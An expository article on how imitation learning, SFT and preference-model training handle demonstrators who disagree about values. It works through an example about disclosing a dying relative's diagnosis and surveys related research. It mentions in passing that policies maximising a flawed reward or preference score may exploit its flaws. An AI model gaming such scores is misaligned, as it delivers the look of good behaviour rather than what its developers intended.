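# Imitation learning from demonstrations that conflict about what is correct

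## Imitation learning, preference models and a worked example

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act from recorded examples of someone else acting. For example, a person guides a robot arm through a task a few hundred times, or writes good answers to several thousand questions, and training adjusts the system until it behaves much as the person did. Engineers use this method where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument that a formula for scoring a robot's behaviour is hard to get right, and that a robot maximising a faulty one may exploit its flaws, so it can be simpler and safer to have an expert demonstrate the task.

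The textbook formulation of imitation learning assumes a single expert policy, which the learner tries to match. Language models now learn by the same methods from answers that many people and other models wrote, and on many questions those people would disagree about what a good answer is. If they hold different values, the demonstrations contain no single correct behaviour. Training still produces a system that behaves in some particular way, and some part of the method determines what that way is.

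### Policies, demonstrations and direct imitation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a robot, the situation is what its sensors register and the action is a motor command. *Select and Improve* (2026) treats a language model as a policy that takes a prompt x and returns a probability distribution over answers y. The probability that policy π gives answer y to prompt x is usually written π(y | x). Because the model draws its answer from this distribution, the same prompt can produce different answers.

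A demonstration is a recorded example of behaviour offered as correct, such as a written answer to a prompt or a sequence of robot actions. The demonstrator is the person or system that produced it. Gammelli and colleagues list the choice of expert as a design decision, and they allow for human operators, existing control programs, historical data and mixtures of several experts. They also warn that imitation may work poorly if the expert's behaviour is inconsistent. That warning is sound when the inconsistency comes from an operator's mistakes, but people with different values will produce inconsistent data just by answering honestly.

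The demonstrator is now often another model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets without commissioning any new human writing. Several of those datasets contain answers generated by earlier models, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Any values those answers express came from the earlier models' training.

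Direct imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains a policy to make the demonstrated actions likely. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and for policies that output probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the standard one, the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −Σ log π(y | x), summed over all demonstrations (x, y)

A demonstration adds about 0.1 to this sum if the policy gives it probability 0.9, about 0.7 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. Giving a demonstrated answer almost no probability therefore adds a lot to the sum, which is why direct imitation of people who disagree tends to produce a mixture of their answers. Every demonstration counts equally, and no term measures whether an answer was good. Where actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, engineers often use a different loss, such as the squared distance between the predicted and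 demonstrated actions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is direct imitation applied to a language model, using prompts paired with demonstrated answers. An answer is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so SFT trains the model to predict the next token of each demonstrated answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that pretraining, the model's first and largest round of training on bulk text, uses the same loss. SFT uses different data, and developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. In the Amazon project, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens counted towards the loss.

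The best-known weakness of direct imitation is that small mistakes can compound, whatever the demonstrators' values. A robot that makes a small mistake may land in a situation that no demonstration covers, make a larger mistake there, and drift further off. Engineers call this covariate shift and treat it by having the expert label the unfamiliar situations as well. That remedy does not resolve a value conflict, because more demonstrations from people who disagree would only record the disagreement more precisely.

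### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward function, which scores how good behaviour is, to explain the demonstrations. It then looks for a policy that scores well on that function. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from cloning with a robot that must cross a city quickly after studying an expert's routes. A cloned policy turns right where the expert turned right, but has little guidance at a junction the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply anywhere. Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function to fit the demonstrations better and adjusting the policy to score better on the current reward function. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that gives zero to everything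 makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Researchers therefore add a further requirement, such as that the expert should outscore the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This approach assumes that one reward function explains all the demonstrations, but there may be several if the demonstrators value different things.

### The usual order of training

Developers rarely stop at imitation learning. Lambert describes a basic three-step sequence: SFT, training a preference model on people's comparisons between answers, and training the policy further against that model. In the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the three steps used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 100,000 comparisons and another 100,000 prompts.

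SFT comes first because a pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions or fragments of a web page. After SFT, it answers the question, and people can then compare its answers.

A preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces the score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer somebody preferred. Comparisons carry information that demonstrations lack. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that comparisons teach "not just what to do but also what not to do". If people rank three or more answers, developers commonly break the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of three answers yields three comparisons.

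To get from pairs to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write r_good for the score of the answer that the person preferred and r_bad for the score of the other. The loss for that pair is then minus the logarithm of the probability above:

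loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the two answers are level, and 2.13 if the preferred answer trails by 2 points. "Good" and "bad" record only one person's choice, so when the people comparing answers disagree, the same answer can be the good one in one pair and the bad one in another.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Chang and colleagues ran one preference model over three public datasets and found that the preferred answers averaged 17.06 in one and −4.23 in another. They caution against concluding that the first dataset is better, because the scores have no common zero.

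Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation. It gives each answer one score, whoever is judging, which matters when people's values conflict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. If the people really do disagree, fitting a single score to their choices in effect combines their preferences into a collective one. The training objective determines how they are combined, usually without anyone having chosen that method.

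IRL and preference models both recover a scoring function from what people do, but IRL uses demonstrations while preference models use comparisons. Lambert says that the underlying problem is the same, but that the methods differ so much that researchers generally treat the two as separate fields.

The third step is preference training. The policy answers prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. It also penalises the policy for leaving the reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the policy that SFT produced. The quantity to maximise is

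average score of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to answers that the reference policy would seldom give. β is the weight on this penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to what SFT taught it. (Halpern and colleagues use 1/β as the weight, so in their formulas a larger β lets the policy move further away.) Developers want the penalty because the preference model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained to maximise its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. As a side effect, the penalty holds the policy near the imitated behaviour it started from. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that later preference training rarely changed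 the values that SFT had set.

Some methods don't use a separate preference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a quantity computed from the policy itself, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so the policy can learn directly from the preference pairs. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and still compares the policy with the reference policy.

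Today's recipes are longer, and their order varies. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. Chang and colleagues placed six other stages between SFT and training against a preference model. They left the preference model for last because its scores are easier to game than a mathematical answer or a software test. But no automatic check can mark advice about a family's private affairs as correct, so developers who want to shape a model's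 answers to such questions have to rely mainly on demonstrations and somebody's comparisons.

### Two questions and one example

This sequence does not require the demonstrators to agree. Both losses can be calculated on conflicting data, and training will still run to the end. Which behaviour does the policy copy when its demonstrators disagree about what is correct? If someone also ranks or scores the conflicting demonstrations, how does that affect the preference model and the policy that preference training produces?

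Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a relative is dying and does not know the diagnosis, and asks whether to reveal it. A demonstrator might write one of three answers. *Tell* advises the user to give the relative the diagnosis, *Withhold* advises keeping it from them, and *Ask* advises first finding out what the relative wants to know. A developer puts the question to 100 demonstrators, who rank the answers as follows.

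| Number of demonstrators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Tell | Ask | Withhold |
| 35 | Withhold | Ask | Tell |
| 20 | Ask | Withhold | Tell |

The numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. All 100 people understand the question in the same way, know the same facts and write equally well, and any two people who recommend Tell count as having given the same answer.

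The disagreement is real. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* that there is no consensus on whether or how to tell patients that they have cancer. Western physicians usually tell the patient directly, while those in China and several other Asian countries more often tell the family, who then decide. The same article cites a meta-analysis of Chinese studies in which about 90% of patients wanted to know their diagnosis and 50% of relatives chose to conceal it. The second figure is rough (95% confidence interval 33% to 67%), and the two come from different sets of studies, but the gap between them is wide. Many medical staff also act against their own preference. Of 190 in Nanjing, 70.5% favoured telling patients directly, but 72.1% left the decision to the family in practice. Among the palliative-care physicians in *Delivering serious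 news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, the most frequent moral conflict was withholding information at a family's request.

There are also serious positions between Tell and Ask, including one that is closer to Tell. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling patients with this brain cancer at the first visit that it cannot be cured and leaving estimates of life expectancy for a later visit, with the patient's preferences influencing the timing and delivery.

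In the example, each demonstrator writes out only their first choice. The SFT data therefore contain 45 Tell answers, 35 Withhold answers and 20 Ask answers, all to the same prompt. The 45 people who wrote Tell all prefer Ask to Withhold, but their written answers don't show this. The developer can use that preference in training only if they also collect the rankings.

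## When two demonstrations conflict

In the example of the dying relative, the demonstrators disagree only because they value different things. In a real dataset, when one answer recommends Tell and another recommends Withhold, the second demonstrator may have different values, but may also have misread the question, written in haste or pictured a different patient. The developer needs to know which, because correcting a mistake improves the data, but changing an answer that reflects different values only replaces one person's judgement with another's.

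A value conflict is a difference between demonstrations that would remain if every demonstrator were skilled, informed and answering the same question. At least one demonstrator must also regard the other's answer as wrong or worse. Otherwise, two drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides would have a value conflict even if neither cares which side the other takes.

### Five kinds of difference

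In the recorded data, four other kinds of difference can look just like a value conflict. Each has its own test.

| Kind of difference | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A demonstrator overlooks the word "not" in the question | The demonstrator rereads the answer later and withdraws it |
| Unequal skill | A novice drops a part that an expert fits onto a peg | The novice prefers the expert's demonstration and comes closer to it with practice |
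| Equally good alternatives | One operator steers left of an obstacle, another steers right | Each is content with the other's demonstration |
| Missing context | One demonstrator pictures an adult patient, another a child | The answers converge once the prompt supplies the detail |
| Value conflict | One demonstrator thinks a family may keep a diagnosis from a patient, another thinks it may not | The difference survives correction, practice and a clearer prompt, and at least one demonstrator rejects the other's answer |

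It makes sense to test for missing context first, since people who are answering different questions can't usefully judge each other's answers.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort disagreements in a similar way among annotators, here the people or models that label text as safe or unsafe. If annotators misunderstand the task, training and quality control help. If the guidelines are ambiguous, the developer should clarify them. If annotators hold different views about harm, the developer has to decide how to accommodate those views.

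Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to tell apart. Their example is a rule that a model's outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clearer wording would have to favour somebody's understanding of those ideals. A developer can therefore remove a value conflict from the data by writing one side's view into the instructions. A clearer prompt meant as a fair test for missing context should add facts about the situation and leave the choice of values to the demonstrators.

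### The diagnosis example and two harder cases

Suppose the developer goes back to the 45 people who wrote Tell and the 35 who wrote Withhold. They all reread their answers and stand by them, which makes a mistake unlikely, and the example already assumes equal skill. Missing context is harder to rule out, because the prompt does not say what the relative would want. The developer could add that the relative has asked to be told everything. If most of the Withhold writers now switch to Tell, they were mainly guessing differently about what the relative wanted. If they still write Withhold, they have a value conflict with the Tell writers over whether a family may override a patient's wishes.

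The 20 people who wrote Ask want to find out the missing detail. Once the prompt supplies it, they have nothing left to ask, and most would presumably follow the relative's wishes. Their answer reflects both the missing information and a view about who should decide.

The rankings only partly show whether demonstrators accept each other's answers. The Tell writers ranked Ask second and Withhold third, but they might accept both, only Ask, or neither. The developer would have to ask them whether they would be content for the chatbot to give each answer. If they said yes to Ask and no to Withhold, their disagreement with the Ask writers would be much milder than with the Withhold writers.

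Facts and values can be difficult to separate. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies why people disagree when they compare chatbot answers. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer describes some, and the other is that physical discipline is not acceptable. Someone who favours the first may believe that mild punishment works and does no lasting harm. Someone who favours the second may believe that it makes animals fearful, or may think it wrong to hurt an animal even if it works. The developer can ask each of them to suppose that the other is right about the facts. Anyone who would then switch answers disagrees about the facts, and anyone who wouldn't switch disagrees about values.

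People may refuse to suppose this, and they may disagree about the facts even when given the same evidence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) summarises psychological research on why people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different judgements. Some confuse scientific facts with personal values, some weigh the evidence differently, and some have different beliefs about how it came about. So full information might end a disagreement even though nobody can provide it. The developer can still record conditional answers, such as what each person would recommend if punishment worked and if it did not.

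Differences in style are often only a matter of taste, but they can also reflect different values. When a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer in the study runs to 356 words and another to 53. Neither author would be likely to object to the other's answer on principle. Another user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer replies that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and tells the user that the assumption is wrong. This difference may involve more than tone, since one demonstrator may regard a direct correction as a matter of honesty and another may think it disrespectful to lecture the user. To find out, the developer could rewrite each answer in the other's style without changing its content, then ask its original author whether the new version is something a chatbot should not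 say or merely not how they would have put it.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All these tests involve going back to the demonstrators, but often a developer has only the recorded demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no number of demonstrations would be enough to identify the mistakes in them. Their argument has five steps.

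1. What people do depends on what they value and on how they turn their values into actions. The values are a reward function, R. The rest is a "planner", p, which includes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases. Together they produce the person's policy, π = p(R).
2. An observer can see only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann generously suppose that the observer knows all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.
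3. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner for which p(R) = π. The proof is short: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
4. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.
5. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any.

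So nobody can identify a mistake from behaviour without also assuming something about what people want or how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In their terms, mistakes belong to the planner and values to the reward function. A Withhold answer is equally consistent with a demonstrator who wants to shield the patient and reasons well, and with one who wants the patient to know and reasons badly.

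They illustrate the point with a poker player, Alice, who matches Bob's bet when she could have folded. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice might match the bet because she wants money and, going by the odds, expects to win. She might also match it because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and, going by his confidence, expects to lose. Opposite aims can therefore lead to the same action. Similarly, the medical staff in Nanjing acted against their own preference, so an observer who saw only what they did could easily infer the wrong preference.

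The fifth step is the most open to challenge. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they construct three absurd ones:

- The person values nothing and simply follows the policy.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, so every action is a success.
- The person disvalues doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst available action.

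A short program can build each of these from the policy, so none is much longer than the shortest explanation available. A short program can also turn a sensible explanation into one that reverses all of a person's values and assumes that the person pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. The predicted behaviour stays the same, and the explanation is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation must be considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For instance, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated, and a detailed account of values and biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would count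 against physics, since a single law listing everything that happens could replace the laws of nature, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because simplicity gives so little reason to prefer a person's values to their opposites.

### Assumptions and questions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that make this possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a system could learn from a few modest assumptions. The simulated demonstrators moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some planned perfectly, while others had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The system had to work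 out both how a demonstrator planned and what the rewards were. It always assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way in similar tasks. In one version it also knew the true rewards for some tasks, and in another it also began by assuming that the demonstrator was close to rational.

The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The average was 89.5% for the version with some known rewards and 86.4% for the version that started from near-rationality. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0%, and assuming rationality with random noise gave 79.7%. When the researchers removed the near-rational starting point, the average fell to 2.6%. Yet this last system predicted behaviour best. With a fully rational demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the system that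 started from near-rationality. It had learned to predict what the demonstrators would do while learning almost nothing about what they wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

These results are encouraging but limited. The demonstrators were simulated, and the version with "some" known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, partly because the neural network that learned to plan was less accurate than an exact planner.

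Other researchers assume that a person who acts clumsily has a simple aim. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a person teaching a robot to hit a puck sometimes misses. The method considers actions close to the demonstrated ones and looks for a simple policy that explains the overall pattern, so the robot learns to hit the puck every time. This approach is reasonable for one person with one aim, but if a developer applied it to the Tell and Withhold answers together, it would treat some of them as failed attempts at something their writers never intended.

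A known bias can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole regardless of which nearby reward is larger. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so only their behaviour shows which reward they prefer.

If the demonstrators are still available, asking them is often easier. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. They stood by 88.6% of their own explanations (1,712 of 1,933). Removing the labels that annotators no longer supported raised agreement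 from 0.35 to 0.50, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mistakes had therefore caused some of the disagreement, but a good deal remained.

Colleagues may accept a label that the annotator who wrote it later rejects. One passage said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5. The annotator later rejected that reasoning, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. A developer who relied on the majority would have kept the label. Asking annotators to review their own labels is also imperfect, because they saw everyone's explanations in the second round and a colleague may have persuaded them to withdraw some labels.

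Answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Questions still help because we need only the mild assumption that people usually mean what they say when they look again. Even that assumption can fail. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) mention a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

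Oesterling and colleagues try to avoid relying on people's explanations. They fit a simple model to each annotator's labels to show which features of a text lead that annotator to call it unsafe. The model predicts more than 80% of labels correctly when the annotators are language models. It can show that two people react to different features, but not whether this is because of their values or how they read the instructions.

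### Why people disagree in practice

Demonstrations for robots often differ because of the demonstrators' habits or skill. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes one operator who reaches across the table and then down to pick up a nut, and another who reaches down and then across. Both ways work, and operators choose between them without thinking, but mixing them can make a policy worse. A policy trained on one proficient operator's demonstrations fitted a square nut onto a peg 38.7% of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, but adding another operator's lowered it to 27.3%. In a task that involved putting a hammer in a drawer, the policy initially succeeded 24.7% of the time. After adding demonstrations from one of four other operators, its success rate ranged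 from 4.0% to 38.0%, depending on the operator.

The operators also differed in ability, so we can't tell from these figures how much is due to habit and how much to skill. As a remedy, the researchers scored how well each new demonstration fit the existing policy and asked operators to adjust, which is reasonable when nobody minds which way the robot reaches.

*Imitation Learning with Inconsistent Demonstrations through Uncertainty-based Data Manipulation* (Valletta, Pérez-Dattari and Kober, 2021) presents a method that detects this kind of conflict automatically. It addresses situations with several equivalent actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side or reaching the same point with the arm's joints in different positions. The method estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that would remain however much similar data one collected. This uncertainty is high at an obstacle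 if half the demonstrations go left and half go right. The algorithm then alters the dataset to reduce the uncertainty, so that a neural network can fit the data properly. In tests on real robots, the resulting policies consistently achieved their objectives. But high uncertainty only shows that demonstrations differ. Tell and Withhold answers would produce it too, and altering the data until they agreed would remove somebody's considered view.

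Zhang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for language models, although their annotators compared answers rather than writing demonstrations. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each.

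| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
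| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

About a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset involved missing context. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, since one annotator might miss an error or think it less serious than another did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. That is probably right, but "individual preferences" includes both a preference for short answers and a moral objection. Disagreements about safety and about how to refuse seem closest to value conflicts. They were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmlessness, and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, so how often values cause disagreement evidently depends on what people ask. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators,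 and agreed only moderately with each other about them.

People are more likely to disagree when the options are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared stories by leading models and often disagreed because they prioritized different qualities, such as a clear narrative or emotional immediacy. When one story was clearly better, the same readers chose it by seven votes to none. If this holds more widely, disagreements over good demonstrations will reflect different priorities more often than disagreements over poor ones.

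Ambiguous material divides both people and models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with human annotators mainly on texts that divide the humans too. Small changes to the prompt also affected most models' labels more on those texts. Rewording a prompt is therefore an easy way to look for ambiguity, although a text may also divide people because their values differ.

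*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to separate some of these causes: the difficulty of an item, an annotator's stable tendencies, momentary lapses, and an annotator's consistent view of what the right label is. If difficult items explain most of the disagreement, it makes sense to assume one correct answer. If certain annotators regularly accept each other's labels and reject other people's, there may be several consistent views.

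They applied this to the *VariErr NLI* judgements and concluded that individual views explained the disagreement better than a single truth. One result supports this conclusion particularly well. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, yet annotators were later less likely to reject their own labels on those items. The ninefold figure is partly due to the researchers using the annotations themselves to define ambiguity, but that does not explain why annotators stood by their labels.

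Other results are more mixed. Differences between items accounted for about four times as much variance as particular pairings of annotators did (0.94 against 0.23). The largest component (1.16) reflected only that some annotators were stricter than others, and there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that experts may agree with other experts, and novices with other novices, so unequal skill can look like a difference in outlook.

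A developer also cannot safely infer people's values from their background. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, and they caution against assuming that members of a group will all judge alike. On the diagnosis question, patients and relatives in the Chinese studies often wanted different things, so a demonstrator's nationality would be a poor guide to their answer.

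## What direct imitation learns from conflicting demonstrations

Suppose the developer leaves the disagreement in the data and trains on all 100 answers to the question about the dying relative. No one has to decide between Tell, Withhold and Ask for training to run, because the loss ranks every possible policy by how well it fits the answers. The best-fitting policy is the imitation target, and it depends on the loss and on what kinds of policy the system can represent.

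### Maximum likelihood copies the shares

Minimising the negative log-likelihood means choosing the policy under which the recorded answers are most probable, so statisticians call it maximum likelihood. Write p_T, p_W and p_A for the probabilities of Tell, Withhold and Ask. Over the 100 demonstrations,

loss = −(45 log p_T + 35 log p_W + 20 log p_A)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so Tell can become more likely only if another answer becomes less likely. Shifting a little probability to Tell lowers the loss at a rate of 45/p_T, and taking it from Withhold raises the loss at a rate of 35/p_W. At the minimum, no shift can lower the loss, so 45/p_T = 35/p_W = 20/p_A. Each probability must then equal that answer's share of the data, which gives p_T = 0.45, p_W = 0.35 and p_A = 0.20.

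The loss at that point is about 104.9. An even three-way split gives 109.9. A policy that gives Tell 98% and the other answers 1% each gives 254.2, nearly all of it from the 55 people who wrote something other than Tell. The same holds for any prompt and any set of answers, because the average loss per demonstration equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the recorded distribution to the policy's, and that divergence is zero only when the two match. (Multiplying the demonstrators' distributions together, instead of averaging them, would favour answers that none of them rules out.)

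Training fixes the probabilities, but the developer still chooses how to turn them into an answer. If the chatbot draws at random from the policy, it recommends Tell 45% of the time, Withhold 35% and Ask 20%. Two siblings who ask separately about the same parent would get different recommendations 63.5% of the time. If the chatbot always gives the most likely answer, it recommends Tell every time, although 55 of the 100 demonstrators prefer Ask to Tell. Developers often choose a middle option by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. Squaring them gives 55% for Tell, 34% for Withhold and 11% for Ask. This setting therefore affects how often the minority's answer appears, even though it looks like a matter of style.

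With real text, the single most likely answer may not contain the most common recommendation. If the 45 Tell writers all word their answers differently and the 35 Withhold writers all use the same sentence, that sentence is the most likely answer.

In simple cases, trained language models come fairly close to the mixture. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models on pairs of conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.434 and 0.414, and Qwen3 gave them 0.366 and 0.373, with the remainder going to other words. How often each answer appears in training also matters. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of correct answers and mutually consistent wrong answers. When half the training answers were wrong, the model favoured the wrong answer in 52.8% of test pairs. That rose to 72.2%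 when 60% were wrong, and to 90.4% when 80% were. The influence of a consistent moral view on the policy likewise depends on how often it occurs, just as it does for a consistent falsehood.

Larger fine-tuning runs often produce less variety than expected. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) report in *SED-SFT* that SFT with the usual loss often leads models to concentrate too heavily on particular response patterns. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that diversity fell during SFT by 62% in one line of models and 38% in another, averaged over 15 tasks. But these figures compare the fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, not with the demonstrations. The paper attributes the larger loss to uniform answers from only two teacher models, so the model may have imitated uniform data well.

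*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and compares it with the same probability under the target distribution. For the diagnosis data, the target value is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365. Models repeated answers more or less often than the target distribution would, depending on the model and dataset, but moved towards the target value with enough SFT data. The mixture is therefore a good description of what maximum likelihood approaches as data increases, but a policy trained on little data may not match it.

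### When the policy outputs a single number

Squared error, a common loss for steering angles, trains a policy that outputs only one angle to predict the mean of the angles demonstrated in each situation. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left and half by steering 30 degrees right. A policy that steers 30 degrees left matches half the demonstrations and is 60 degrees out on the rest, so its average squared error is 1,800. A policy that drives straight ahead is 30 degrees out every time, so its average squared error is 900, the lowest possible for a single angle. The best-fitting policy therefore drives straight at the obstacle, which no driver did. If 60 drivers go left and 40 go right, it steers 6 degrees left and probably still hits the obstacle.

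This result also comes from maximum likelihood, but with a narrower family of policies. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that maximum likelihood reduces to squared error if the policy must describe the possible actions by a single bell curve. That curve can't have one peak on the left and another on the right, so the best fit is centered on the average. A language model can give each token its own probability, so it doesn't have to blend Tell and Withhold into a partial disclosure.

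Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that, in practice, a neural network trained by squared error sometimes settles on one of the demonstrated actions instead of their average. In their driving simulations, the squared-error policy could follow a route but could not represent both a left and a right turn at the same junction.

Many roboticists now use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so these policies should be able to reproduce a mixture of demonstrated actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested this with a robot that had to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees. Both directions worked equally well, and the researchers paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, so neither direction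 had an advantage. They trained ten policies that differed only in their random seeds. Each policy favoured one direction, which varied from seed to seed. On average, the policies pushed the block in their favoured direction 97.6% of the time, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts.

When the researchers calculated the noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations instead of training a network to do it, both directions appeared about equally often, so diffusion itself does not make this imbalance inevitable. They argue that leftward and rightward actions look alike under enough noise, so the network learns an average response, and small chance effects in training then push it toward one direction. Pairing similar actions with similar noise during training raised the share of the rarer direction by 6 to 14.6 times in three tasks.

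It hardly matters which direction the robot learns to turn a block. But if the two directions had represented two views of what the robot ought to do, its behaviour would have reflected only one of them, and which one would have depended on the random seed.

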